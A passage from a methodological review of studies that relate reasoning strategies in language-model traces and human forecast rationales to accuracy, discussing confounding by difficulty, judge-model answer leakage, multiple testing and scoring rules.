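If a model answers a question correctly in every trace or in none, c̃ is always zero, and the question provides no evidence about whether the strategy goes with correct answers. Questions also drop out if the strategy appears in all of their traces or in none. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled 250 problems, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B produced traces both with and without planning for only 69 of them. The estimate for planning is therefore based on about a quarter of the problems, which may not be typical.

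The always-right and always-wrong questions drop out under some methods but not others. In the formula for b, they add nothing to the numerator but still add to the denominator if use of the strategy varies, which pulls b towards zero. In logistic regression with a separate intercept for each question, they don't affect the estimate, because an infinitely high or low intercept fits them perfectly.

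Beck (2018), in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect*, showed the difference with political data on whether a country's leader had a graduate degree. A linear model fitted to all 1,146 observations gave an association with democracy of 26.0 percentage points. Excluding the 190 observations from countries where no leader ever had such a degree raised the estimate to 29.5 points, almost the same as the 29.7 points from logistic regression. The loss of data can be much larger. Beck mentions a study of armed disputes in which 93% of the data had no influence on the result.

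Feng and colleagues removed the always-right and always-wrong questions. Nyandwi and colleagues seem to have kept them wherever use of the strategy varied. About 88% of the reasoning model's answers were correct, so many of its per-question lifts were probably zeros from problems it always solved. An average that includes these zeros describes the whole benchmark, while one that excludes them describes only the questions whose outcome was in doubt. Beck recommends reporting both averages.

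### Mixed-effects logistic regression

A mixed-effects model gives each question its own intercept but assumes that the intercepts follow a bell curve:

logit P(correct) = β₀ + β₁s + u(question), with u ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The logit of a probability P is the logarithm of its odds, ln[P / (1 − P)]. A question with a high u is easy, and β₁ is the association between the strategy and correct answers. The bell curve keeps the intercepts finite and stabilises them when there are only a few traces per question. With so few traces, estimating the intercepts freely can bias a logistic regression. Beck puts the safe minimum at about 20 observations per group, more than the 8 or 16 traces per question in these studies. Conditional logistic regression avoids the bias, but its results can't be converted into percentage points.

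The mixed model's weakness is that it assumes a question's difficulty is unrelated to how often the language model uses the strategy on it, which is false in the backtracking example. The estimate of β₁ then mixes the within-question association with the misleading comparison between easy and hard questions. Always-right questions stay in the mixed model, but they contribute through that second comparison. More traces per question reduce the problem, and so does adding the question's average use of the strategy as another predictor. Feng and colleagues fitted a mixed model without that predictor. Wherever their fixed-effects correlation was significant, the mixed model gave a significant result with the same sign, so the weakness probably didn't matter much for those findings.

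Using a single β₁ also means assuming that the strategy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. In the backtracking example, the factor is 2.1 on easy questions (odds of 19 to 1 with backtracking and 9 to 1 without) and 1.6 on hard ones. Backtracking is therefore more strongly associated with correct answers on easy questions when the difference is measured in odds, but on hard questions when it is measured in percentage points.

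### Scoring a forecast against the crowd

People usually make one forecast on a question, or a few, so there may not be enough rationales by the same person for a within-question comparison. Researchers can compare each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question instead:

Relative score = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (forecast − outcome)²

A positive score means that the forecast was more accurate than the crowd's. Suppose the crowd gives a central bank rate cut a 30% chance and the forecast gives it 25%. If the bank leaves its rate unchanged, the score is 0.09 − 0.0625 = 0.0275. If it cuts, the score is 0.49 − 0.5625 = −0.0725. Karvetski and colleagues used this score, with the median of the previous 11 forecasters as the crowd, to compare each forecast with others made at about the same time.

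The method assumes that the crowd's error is a fair measure of how hard the question was at that time. It also doesn't put all questions on the same scale. If the crowd gives an event 2% and it doesn't happen, nobody can beat the crowd by more than 0.0004, while someone who said 20% does worse than the crowd by 0.0396. A strategy that people use mainly on near-certain questions can therefore hardly earn a good score.

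*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) went a step further by dividing by the spread of scores on each question:

Standardised score = (Brier score − question mean) / question standard deviation

The study needed to correct for question difficulty because the forecasters chose their own questions and could have lowered their raw Brier scores by picking easy ones. Standardising the scores makes questions more comparable, but it can turn a trivial difference into a large one when nearly everyone gives the same forecast.

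### A slip can mislead on a single question

Holding the question fixed doesn't make its traces equal. Suppose a model writes 100 traces on one question and makes an early slip in half of them. It backtracks only after a slip:

| Traces | With backtracking | Without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Early slip | 18 of 30 right (60%) | 2 of 20 right (10%) |
| No slip | none | 45 of 50 right (90%) |
| All | 18 of 30 right (60%) | 47 of 70 right (67%) |

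The within-question lift for backtracking is −7 points, although after a slip, accuracy is 50 points higher with backtracking than without it. Slips confound the within-question comparison because they lead to backtracking and also make a correct answer less likely. None of the corrections for question difficulty can remove this confounding.

If the model had never backtracked, about 3 of the 30 traces would have been right instead of 18, and total accuracy would have fallen from 65% to 50%. The lift is therefore a poor guide to how to instruct the model. It is still useful for choosing among finished answers, where a trace without backtracking is slightly preferable because it is right 67% of the time.

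The 50-point estimate assumes that the 30 slips were no easier to repair than the 20. A model may notice a wrong sign in the arithmetic but miss a misreading of the question, and the wrong sign is also easier to fix. If so, part of the 50 points comes from the kind of slip rather than from backtracking. Slips are also difficult to label. If a judge overlooks slips that the model repaired, the group with slips loses some of its successes, and backtracking looks less useful than it is.

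Real studies face the same ambiguity. Feng and colleagues found that traces with more reviewing were usually less accurate than others on the same question, which could mean that reviewing lowers accuracy or that models review more after making mistakes. Nyandwi and colleagues found that self-correction was much more strongly associated with correct answers among traces with a detected failure than among all traces. They say that their within-question comparison controls for difficulty but not for how well the reasoning in a trace was already going.

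### Differences between models and subjects

Pooling traces from several models can distort lift, much as pooling questions does. Among the image-processing models in Nyandwi and colleagues' study, expressing uncertainty had a lift of −30.2 points for reasoning models and −24.8 points for the others, but −16.1 points when the two groups were pooled. The reasoning models expressed doubt far more often and were also more accurate, which hid part of the negative association. Feng and colleagues avoid this by calculating each association within a single model, then looking for patterns that recur across models.

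The mix of subjects can distort the comparison in a similar way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how often an error in a trace carried through to the answer. Overall, 33.5% of early errors did and 22.5% of late ones, perhaps because late errors had fewer steps left to affect. But among errors with only three or four steps left, late ones carried through slightly more often than early ones (30.6% against 29.4%). Many of those late errors came from a set of hard reasoning tasks with short traces, where the rate was 38.1%, compared with 4.8% for school mathematics.

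Question fixed effects remove such differences in level between subjects, since each question belongs to one subject. But the association between a strategy and correct answers can still differ from subject to subject. If checking is associated with correct answers in mathematics and with wrong ones in law, the average association may be close to zero and describe neither subject accurately.

### Trace length as cause and consequence

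Longer traces contain more of almost every strategy and may also differ in accuracy, so it seems sensible to hold length constant. Some researchers also use length to stand in for difficulty, which it measures poorly. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search algorithm. They could measure difficulty exactly by counting the steps the algorithm needs. Trace length tracked difficulty reasonably well only on mazes like those in training. On 100 grids with no walls, the easiest problems, the model found only five valid routes and sometimes kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens. A model trained only on mazes may differ from a general language model, but the result shows that a long trace does not always mean a hard problem.

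Controlling for the length of a reasoning trace doesn't also control for the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how directly traces proceed and corrected the scores for trace length. On programming problems, reasoning models' corrected scores still correlated with difficulty, at +0.40 among correct traces and +0.10 among incorrect ones.

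Length can also be a consequence of the strategy, because backtracking adds words. Suppose backtracking typically turns a 400-word trace into a 600-word one. Looking only at 600-word traces would then mean comparing traces with backtracking to traces that grew long for some other reason, such as confusion, and backtracking could look better than it is. Backtracking can't affect the number of words before the first backtrack, so that number is a safer control than total length. Total length may still be useful as a check, and Nyandwi and colleagues found broadly the same ranking of behaviours within groups of traces with similar word counts.

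### Confidence that follows from having the answer

A confident closing sentence can have a large lift without making the answer more likely to be correct, because the model writes it after working out the answer. Comparing outputs for the same question can't rule out this kind of *reverse causation*.

A model may sometimes have largely settled on an answer before the trace begins. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) measured how strongly models favoured particular answers before they wrote any reasoning. When the initial preference was strong, a right answer was more likely to stay right and a wrong one to stay wrong, regardless of the question's difficulty. If a model favours the right answer from the start, it may write a confident trace and answer correctly without the trace contributing anything.

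The order of events in a trace is only weak evidence against this. Nyandwi and colleagues found that well-calibrated confidence first appeared about 35% of the way through a trace on average, and before the model committed to its answer in 91% of cases. But one answer can become the most likely long before the model writes it.

They also compared lucky guesses (correct answers with faulty reasoning) with traces whose reasoning was sound. In text-only models, the judge marked confidence as well calibrated in 3.4% of the lucky guesses and 95.9% of the sound traces. This suggests that the label reflects more than whether the answer was correct. However, a confident trace with faulty reasoning is, by definition, not well calibrated. The judge also saw the correct answer, and comparing traces within the same question doesn't remove that leakage.

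### Testing many strategies at once

A study that tests enough strategies will, by chance, find some that appear to work. Suppose a researcher tests 60 strategies, none of which is associated with accuracy, and counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. On average, three will pass. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false result is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.08% here.

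Karvetski and colleagues started with 60 patterns and tested the 50 that remained after they dropped the rarest. At the 5% level, 28 correlated significantly with the accuracy of individual forecasts, where chance would produce two or three. At the 0.1% level, 23 did, where chance would rarely produce even one. The team had registered the expected direction of each association in advance, and 21 of the 23 matched. So chance can't explain most of the results, but with 55,463 forecasts, even a correlation of 0.02 was significant, and that is too weak to be of much use.

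Picking the strongest of many measures creates a related problem, because chance has usually inflated the top result. The failed-step fraction was one of 15 measures that Feng and colleagues calculated from diagrams of the traces. With ten models and two sets of questions, there were 300 possible tests, and about 15 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. But the failed-step fraction's association with correctness had the same direction in all ten models on both sets, which is much harder to explain by chance. The measure also did well when they used it to choose answers to new problems from AIME 2025.

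Counting traces can make results look more certain than they are. Sixteen traces on each of 300 questions give 4,800 traces, but if a strategy happens to suit one question, all 16 traces on that question will reflect it. To estimate the uncertainty, a researcher should therefore repeatedly resample whole questions, keeping each one's traces together. In forecasting, even questions can be hard to count. Murphy's 400 questions included some that appeared on two dates, so only 355 were distinct, and many had several outcomes because they asked about more than one future date.

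## What goes with correct answers in mathematics, science and logic

In mathematics, science and logic, correct traces tend to contain more decomposition and checking, fewer abandoned attempts and less expressed doubt than incorrect ones. Confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning has one of the largest reported associations with correctness, but this association is also one of the hardest to trust, because the judge model had the right answer when it labelled each trace.

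### Nine behaviours and their lifts

Nyandwi and colleagues ran 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Eight are reasoning models, and the rest are standard models, which were not trained to write long traces. The text-only models answered problems from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects) and LogiQA2 (logical reasoning). The other models answered three sets of questions about images. The judge recorded which of nine behaviours were present in each of the 15,282 traces.

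*Planning* means breaking the problem into steps, so it is close to decomposition. *Hypothesis testing* means considering alternatives, and *self-correction* means revising an earlier step, which includes backtracking. *Knowledge alignment* means using the right facts or methods for the subject, and *self-awareness* means noting that the information given doesn't settle some point. *Confidence calibration* requires confidence to match the reasoning, while *uncertainty acknowledgement* requires only explicit doubt.

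The table shows the lift of each behaviour in percentage points. The last two columns compare traces for the same question, using eight traces per problem from the reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3-4B on MATH-500.

| Behaviour | Pooled, text | Pooled, images | Same question, reasoning | Same question, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | +80.3 | +53.7 | +59.6 | +72.8 |
| Confidence calibration | +79.6 | +72.2 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
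| Self-awareness | +52.7 | +62.0 | +18.7 | +15.8 |
| Goal tracking | +52.5 | +30.6 | +40.5 | +43.4 |
| Evidence citation | +49.1 | +34.9 | +29.9 | +26.8 |
| Planning | +26.3 | +6.6 | +12.0 | +13.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +20.1 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgement | −13.9 | −16.1 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

The pooled and same-question columns cover different models and questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of difficulty alone. Calibration is strongly positive in every column, hypothesis testing is close to zero, and acknowledging uncertainty is either neutral or negative. The results for self-correction depend more on the model. On a set of math questions about images, its same-question lift was 15.3 points for a reasoning model and 6.2 for the standard version.

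Larger commercial models show a similar ranking. When seven models from five providers answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the lift was +77.9 for calibration, +14.1 for self-correction, −2.5 for hypothesis testing and −23.2 for acknowledging uncertainty. These labels cover only the response a user sees, which may omit much of the reasoning.

Most labels with a large lift assess how well the model did something, while those with a small lift only record that it did it. The contrast is clearest in the image questions, where traces that mentioned details of the image were correct slightly less often than the rest (a lift of −3.3), but traces whose claims about the image were accurate had a lift of +60.9. Accurate perception plausibly leads to correct answers, but a judge who knows the answer can also use it to decide whether a claim was accurate, knowledge was appropriate or confidence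 was justified.

### Does the calibration label contain the answer?

GPT-4o received the question, the correct answer and the model's full output. In a single response, it stated whether the model had reached the right conclusion, whether that conclusion was a lucky guess, and whether the model's confidence was well calibrated.

Of the 4,362 text traces that the judge marked as calibrated, 99.6% were correct and about 17 were wrong. Among the commercial models' responses on GPQA Diamond, about one of 794 was wrong. A set of well-calibrated traces this large should include more wrong answers, because under the study's definition a wrong trace can be well calibrated if the model expresses doubt where its reasoning is weak.

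A shortage of doubt didn't cause this either. The reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 49.7% of their incorrect text traces, but the judge marked only 1.0% of them as calibrated. Feng and colleagues cut traces short at several points, had the model answer eight times from each, and found that the answers converged towards the end whether or not they were right. If wrong traces usually start with doubt but become confident by the end, the judge may have been right to label so few of them calibrated. But the figures would also look like this if the judge mostly used "calibrated" to mean "confident and right".

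Such a judge would produce the reported lift almost automatically. If it ignored the wording of every trace and marked a random 85% of the correct answers as calibrated, but none of the wrong ones, the lift would be 80 points with these text models' accuracy of about 62%. That is practically the same as the 79.6 in the table.

The study's first reply to this kind of objection is that the judge rarely marked lucky guesses as calibrated, so a right answer alone wasn't enough to earn the label. But the judge also decided which answers were lucky guesses, so the label may mean something like "a right answer, reached by reasoning that the judge approved of", which would still guarantee a large lift.

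Comparing traces on the same question doesn't help either. If six of eight traces are correct and the judge marks five of those six, and no others, as calibrated, accuracy is 100% with the label and 33% without it, a lift of 67 points regardless of any statements about confidence in the traces.

Nyandwi and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the judge's labels from Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it processed its own traces. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random trace with the label higher than a random trace without it (guessing gives 0.5). Among correct traces only, the AUC for the calibration label was 0.77 in the reasoning version of the model and 0.89 in the standard version, so the probes must have picked up something other than correctness.

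The probes may be detecting something other than calibration. They learned from the judge's labels, so they would do equally well if the judge was responding to tidy reasoning or a lack of hesitation. They also couldn't be tested on incorrect traces, where it matters most, because the judge had marked only about four of the reasoning version's 238 incorrect traces and about two of the standard version's 305 as calibrated.

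The remaining checks address other kinds of error. The team flipped up to 20% of the labels at random, and the ranking of behaviours hardly changed, but leakage is not random. Three other judge models relabelled 600 mathematics traces, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.81 against GPT-4o on calibration, but agreement between judges doesn't rule out leakage. All of these checks rely on labels that may contain the answer, so they can't settle the objection. The study includes no run with the answer hidden.

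Self-awareness may have a similar problem. The label should apply when a model notes that the given information is insufficient, yet the judge applied it to 52.6% of the reasoning models' traces on MATH-500, where the problems normally provide everything needed. Overall, the judge applied it to 56.7% of correct text traces and 4.6% of incorrect ones. Perhaps the judge used the label as general praise. Self-correction and uncertainty acknowledgement are less prone to this problem because they depend on explicit wording such as "that's not correct" or "I'm not sure".

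### Decomposition and verification

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, graded the answers in a separate step. They wrote 30 problems that need no special expertise, including word problems and everyday situations to diagnose, such as why a close friend takes a day or more to answer texts. Fifteen models each answered every problem once. GPT-4.1 scored each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, with 0 for absent, 1 for partly present and 2 for present, and the team adjusted the scores for length.

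| Element | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining (working from known facts towards the goal) | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Decomposition | 1.62 | 1.13 |
| Evaluation (judging overall progress) | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Verification (checking a step or conclusion) | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Backtracking | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Verification stands out because its score was almost four times as high in correct traces as in incorrect ones. But the comparison pools models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and larger models may both verify more and be right more often. Each model produced only one trace per problem, so no model has both a correct and an incorrect trace on the same problem to compare. The averages imply that only about 90 of the 450 traces were incorrect. On open-ended problems, GPT-4.1 graded each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so "correct" partly means resembling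 that response.

Some evidence for decomposition comes from comparing responses to the same question. Planning had a lift of 12 to 14 points on MATH-500, but in a similar comparison on image questions the lift was only 0.2 points for the reasoning version and 2.8 for the standard version. The mathematics result is less exposed to leakage than the calibration result, because a plan is visible in the text whether or not it works.

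Nyandwi and colleagues have no separate label for verification, and some of it may have been counted as calibration. In one of their examples, a model calculates that a 40-calorie snack provides 2% of a daily requirement of 2,000 calories. It repeats the calculation with a fraction, then reasons that 1% is 20 calories and 100% is 2,000, and writes that the agreement makes it more confident. They present this as calibration, but it could equally be called verification. Under their scheme, a successful check can count as calibration, and a check that finds an error can count as self-correction.

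Incoherent reasoning is a weaker sign of a wrong answer in models than in people. Li and colleagues also recorded 1,346 attempts by people who thought aloud while solving the same problems. People's reasoning scored 1.81 for logical coherence when they were right and 1.02 when they were wrong, a difference of 0.79. For the models, the difference was only 0.18.

The kind of problem matters too. In a larger collection of 192,212 traces, the team measured association with *positive pointwise mutual information*:

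PPMI = max(0, log [P(strategy and correct) / (P(strategy) × P(correct))])

The measure is zero if a strategy and correct answers occur together no more often than by chance. The average over all 28 elements was 0.091 on well-structured problems, such as algorithmic ones, and 0.217 on ill-structured problems, such as dilemmas. The measure can go higher where accuracy is lower, but accuracy was 57.5% on the ill-structured problems and 62.4% on the well-structured ones, a difference far too small to explain the result. Li and colleagues suggest that success on well-structured problems depends more on carrying out a known procedure correctly, which a label of "present" doesn't capture. The measure also can't identify strategies that go with errors, because it sets negative associations to zero.

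### Self-correction, reviewing and backtracking

In one trace, Qwen3-4B calculates 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. It pairs the terms and gets −50, then groups them differently and gets −51. It recounts the second grouping, finds that it left out the first term, and correctly answers −50, a kind of correction that is possible only after a mistake.

Self-correction had a lift of 39 points among 4,778 traces in which the judge detected at least one failure, such as an invalid step or a misread question. Nyandwi and colleagues call a correct answer after a failure a *recovery*. On MATH-500, reasoning models recovered in 40.8% of traces with a failure, and standard models in 17.8%.

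However, the list of failures includes lucky guesses, which are correct by definition. Standard models have a higher recovery rate than reasoning models on LogiQA2 (24.5% against 11.1%), but most of their recoveries were probably lucky guesses. The published rates imply that recoveries made up about 13% of the standard models' answers, and lucky guesses made up 11.8%. The same calculation suggests that about two thirds of the reasoning models' recoveries on MATH-500 were lucky guesses. The 39 points may partly reflect which faulty traces happened to end in the right answer, rather than how often models repaired their mistakes.

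The association with self-correction is weaker in larger models. For a family of Qwen models that process images, the lift of self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, while the lift of calibration rose from 57.7 to 68.7. Each figure pools a reasoning version of the model with a standard one. At 2 billion parameters, the reasoning version corrected itself far more often (64.0% against 4.7%) and was more accurate (72.0% against 53.7%). By the covariance formula for difficulty levels, which also works for model versions, the differences between the two versions account for about 12 of the 30 points at 2 billion parameters, but only about 1 point at 32 billion. The rest of the lift also falls, from about 18 points to 5, perhaps because larger models make fewer mistakes that they can repair.

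Feng and colleagues found the opposite association for a broader category. They measured the share of each trace that was *review*, which includes rereading, checking, restating and abandoning earlier material. A script split the traces at phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and another model, Llama 4 Maverick, labelled each piece as review or progress. The model's labels matched human labels on 88.6% of the text in 30 traces (a kappa of about 0.77). By the human labels, 64% of that text was review.

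For most of the ten models, traces with a larger share of review were correct less often than other traces on the same question, on competition mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond. This pattern was most consistent on the three hardest of the six levels of competition problems. On easier problems, some DeepSeek models were correct more often when they reviewed more.

Unlike the other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more often correct on the competition problems when its traces contained more review. All its traces were produced at one temperature, while the other models' traces came from several, which may explain part of the difference. Claude may also review more effectively, and the correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

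The positive result for self-correction and the negative one for review are compatible. A trace counts as self-correcting if it contains at least one successful correction, regardless of how many further checks it makes. The share of review rises with every sentence of checking or restating, even if that sentence changes nothing. Qwen3-4B also solved most of the problems in its same-question comparison, whereas the negative association with review was clearest on hard problems.

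Results for backtracking are mixed even within one study. Li and colleagues found that backtracking was more common in correct traces on the 30 everyday problems, but was associated with failure on algorithmic problems in the larger collection. Neither comparison holds the question fixed, so the second result could arise because harder problems lead to both more backtracking and more failures.

### Abandoned attempts and length

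The failed-step fraction was more consistently associated with correct answers than review was, even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To calculate this fraction, Feng and colleagues had Claude turn each trace into a diagram, with a different colour for steps in abandoned attempts, without showing it the correct answers. Shorter traces were also more often correct for most models, but this association was less consistent.

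The position of the first failed step made almost no difference. In mathematics, traces with a longer direct path from the problem to the answer were more often correct for nearly all models. A correct trace therefore tends to have more steps that contribute to the answer, not simply fewer steps in total. As with backtracking after a slip, an early misunderstanding could cause both the abandoned attempts and the wrong answer.

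The diagrams can help to choose among finished answers. The failed-step fraction improved the choice among 64 answers on AIME 2025, and did the same on GPQA Diamond for every model tested. Length and the share of review also helped most models, although choosing the shortest trace didn't help GPT-oss-120B on AIME.

Such gains don't show that short traces cause correct answers. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test on other competition problems, choosing Qwen's shortest trace, or the one with the least review, reduced its accuracy to zero. They suspect that Qwen had trained on those problems, but its shortest outputs may instead have been incomplete. Either could explain the drop without short traces causing wrong answers, and the gains for other models could also have another explanation.

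Length predicts correctness less well when the traces come from different models, because some models write more than others whether or not they are right. *ReasonOps* (Lee et al.) paired correct and incorrect traces on the same problem and could tell them apart by length in about 51% of cases, hardly better than guessing.

### Doubt and alternatives on easy and hard problems

In two wrong answers, Qwen3-4B finds the correct result but expresses doubt about it after inventing an answer that contradicts it. One question asks which way a figure skater faces if she starts facing north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. The model works out that she faces east, then writes that "the solution says west", although the question includes no solution, and gets the answer wrong. In the other case, it correctly finds that the smallest allowed integer is 1, then writes that the correct answer is 3,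 looks for a reason to reject 1, and answers 3.

Doubt can also accompany a correct answer. When the same model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, it reaches a division by zero in the usual formula for the angle. It writes that it is confused, derives the angle another way, and gets it right. This may be why uncertainty had almost no same-question lift for the reasoning version. The standard version expressed doubt much less often, and when it did, it was more often wrong.

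*ReasonOps* gives evidence on doubt with no risk of answer leakage, because its program assigns labels from sentence openings alone. Lee and colleagues divided their seven labels into two groups. *Committal* moves start a step, state facts or constraints, or draw a conclusion. *Reflective* moves raise a complication, suggest a possibility or backtrack. Across all problems, reflective moves were more common in incorrect traces than in correct ones, especially raising complications and suggesting possibilities.

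They then separated easy problems, which more than two thirds of their 12 models solved, from hard ones, which fewer than one third solved. On easy problems, committal moves made up about 72% of the labels in correct traces and 54% in incorrect ones. The balance of the two groups distinguished correct from incorrect traces fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76. On hard problems, the shares were about 65% in correct traces and 67% in incorrect ones, and the AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing.

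Lee and colleagues conclude that reflection helps on hard problems and harms performance on easy ones. The data show only a correlation on easy problems, so they don't establish that reflection causes the harm. They don't support a benefit on hard problems either, because the difference there was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Towards the end of hard problems, correct traces did have relatively more suggestions of possibilities and fewer conclusions than incorrect ones, by up to 6.6 percentage points, which hints at a benefit. But the team found this pattern after the broader comparison of the two groups had shown no clear difference, so it needs a test on new data.

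Differences between models could also explain the result on easy problems. If most models solve a problem, the incorrect traces come mainly from the weaker ones, which may happen to use more reflective phrases. Model differences could also explain how well the study predicted correctness. Given two traces on the same problem, a classifier trained on the sequence of labels picked the correct one 70.1% of the time, and 66.4% when it saw only the first half of each trace. Its accuracy was 80.1% on AIME but only 61.2% on MATH-500. The traces on each problem seem to come from different models, each with a recognisable style, so the classifier may have learned which styles belong to the stronger models rather than what a good attempt looks like.

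Longer deliberation did not clearly help in logic. Standard models scored 58.4% on LogiQA2 and reasoning models 54.1%, even though the judge found skipped steps in 34.2% of the standard models' traces and only 20.3% of the reasoning models' traces. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that recognising the form of an argument quickly helps on these questions. But across all the text benchmarks, traces with skipped steps were correct far less often than the rest. Perhaps the standard models did better for some other reason and skipped steps they didn't need.

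### What reasoning training amplifies

Reasoning models use some strategies much more than standard models do. Depending on the benchmark, self-correction appeared in 21–55% of reasoning models' traces and 3–15% of standard models' traces, hypothesis testing in 22–52% and 4–18%, and uncertainty acknowledgement in 25–85% and 4–28%. These three behaviours have the lowest lifts on text questions. Calibration and knowledge alignment have much higher lifts, but how often they appeared differed far less between the two kinds of model. On MATH-500, for example, the judge marked 66.1% of reasoning models' traces and 67.9% of standard models' traces as calibrated. Nyandwi and colleagues call this mismatch between increased use and lift the *Amplification-Lift Gap*.

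Part of the gap follows from the definition of amplification. A behaviour counts as amplified if it is at least three times as common in reasoning models as in standard models. That is impossible for a behaviour that already appears in 68% of standard traces, or for planning, which appears in 92% of the standard models' traces on MATH-500. The three amplified behaviours all started from low rates.

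If the calibration label largely reflects correct answers, it also can't rise much unless accuracy does. Reasoning and standard models were about equally accurate on MMLU-Pro (51.4% and 51.5%), so a large rise in calibration there would have been surprising. It is more certain that reasoning models express far more doubt, although doubt does not go with correct answers. Self-correction's low lift is weaker evidence of wasted effort, since models usually correct themselves after making a mistake.

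The extra self-correction can appear before any reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. The team compared two versions of OLMo-3 that developers had trained from the same base model using only example responses. The version trained on reasoning traces corrected itself in 34.5% of cases, while the other did so in 1.0%. Imitating examples was evidently enough to produce the behaviour, though the comparison doesn't show what later training adds.

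### The same strategy under different definitions

The table lines up the results by strategy. A dash means that the study has no comparable result.

| Strategy | Nyandwi and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Positive in text, weak with images | – | Positive | – |
| Verification | No separate label | Negative for most models, as part of review | Strongly positive | Mixed with other ways of starting a step |
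| Backtracking | Positive, as part of self-correction | Negative, as abandoned steps | Positive on everyday problems, negative on algorithmic ones | Slightly negative |
| Considering alternatives | Close to zero | – | – | Negative overall, unclear on hard problems |
| Expressing doubt | Negative or close to zero | – | – | Negative, as raising complications |
| Calibrated confidence | Strongly positive, but the judge knew the answer | – | – | – |

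Findings about verification depend heavily on how each study defines it. Li and colleagues count a check of a particular step or conclusion. Feng and colleagues group checking with restating and abandoning earlier work, so repetition could hide a benefit from useful checks. Lee and colleagues' program puts "let me verify" in the same cluster as "let me think", and that cluster belongs to the committal group. A trace full of checks could therefore count as highly committal in one study and as mostly review in another.

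Studies can use the same name for different behaviours. For Nyandwi and colleagues, self-awareness means recognising the limits of the information in the question. For Li and colleagues, it means judging one's own knowledge and abilities, and people who got a problem wrong sometimes said they weren't good at that type of problem. A positive association with correct answers for the first behaviour wouldn't contradict a negative one for the second.

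None of the four studies has a label for using a base rate. In one LogiQA2 question, the task is to find the flaw in the argument that right-handed people are more accident-prone because they have most household accidents. Qwen3-4B reaches the correct answer by using the base rate, which is that most people are right-handed. Its trace includes the example that if 90% of people are right-handed but have only 50% of the accidents, their accident rate is lower than that of left-handed people. The published label for this trace is self-awareness.

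## What goes with accuracy in forecasting

Forecasting is in some ways better than mathematics for studying reasoning strategies. Tournament organisers teach people named strategies, such as starting from a base rate, and ask them to explain each forecast in a short *rationale*, so the strategies are often explicit. The outcome comes weeks or months later, so a judge model can label a rationale before anyone knows the answer. That would rule out the answer leakage that makes the mathematics results on calibrated confidence hard to trust.

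The drawback is that a single outcome is a noisy measure of a probability. If an event has a true probability p, a forecast f has this expected score:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Part of a forecast's expected Brier score comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. Suppose a central bank has a 30% chance of cutting its rate. A forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.2325 for a forecast of 45% (lower is better). But in the 30% of cases where the bank does cut, the 45% forecast gets the better score (0.3025 against 0.49). It would take about 150 independent questions of this kind for the better forecaster's average lead to reach twice its standard error. A strategy can therefore be associated with much better judgement and still correlate only weakly with the accuracy of single forecasts.

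### Comparison classes and opposing views in human forecasts

The evidence from people is older and larger than the evidence from models. Karvetski and colleagues (2022) tested two habits they expected to go with accuracy. One is using a *comparison class*, a set of similar past cases that yields a base rate. Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Only the second used a comparison class. The other habit is *dialectical* reasoning, weighing conflicting considerations ("however") instead of piling up reasons for the same conclusion ("moreover").

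Software scored both habits from the text. The team trained a classifier on 200 rationales to detect comparison classes, and it relied on words such as "year", "past" and "average". Its scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, so the measure is rough.

The team averaged the scores over each person's rationales and correlated them with that person's accuracy relative to others. Among 485 participants in a 2019 tournament who took part through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the correlation was 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical reasoning. In the Good Judgment Project, which won an earlier tournament run by a US intelligence agency, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28, based on 1,948 yearly records of individual forecasters. Giving more reasons was a weaker sign of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.11 in 2019, no better than the 0.12 for word count.

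Length explains part of these results, because longer rationales scored higher on both habits, with correlations above 0.7 in the 2019 data. At a correlation of exactly 0.7, controlling for length would reduce the figure for comparison classes from 0.18 to about 0.14.

The higher figures from the Good Judgment Project may also reflect how it organised people. The sample combines untrained individuals with *superforecasters*, the top performers of earlier years, who had training and worked in teams. In the fourth year, superforecasters wrote 83 words per rationale and scored 0.39 standard deviations above average, while untrained people working alone wrote 28 words and scored 0.07 standard deviations below average. Training and teamwork may have increased both accuracy and the use of comparison classes, so pooling the groups could inflate the correlation between the two, as pooling models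 can.

### Sixty patterns in 55,463 rationales

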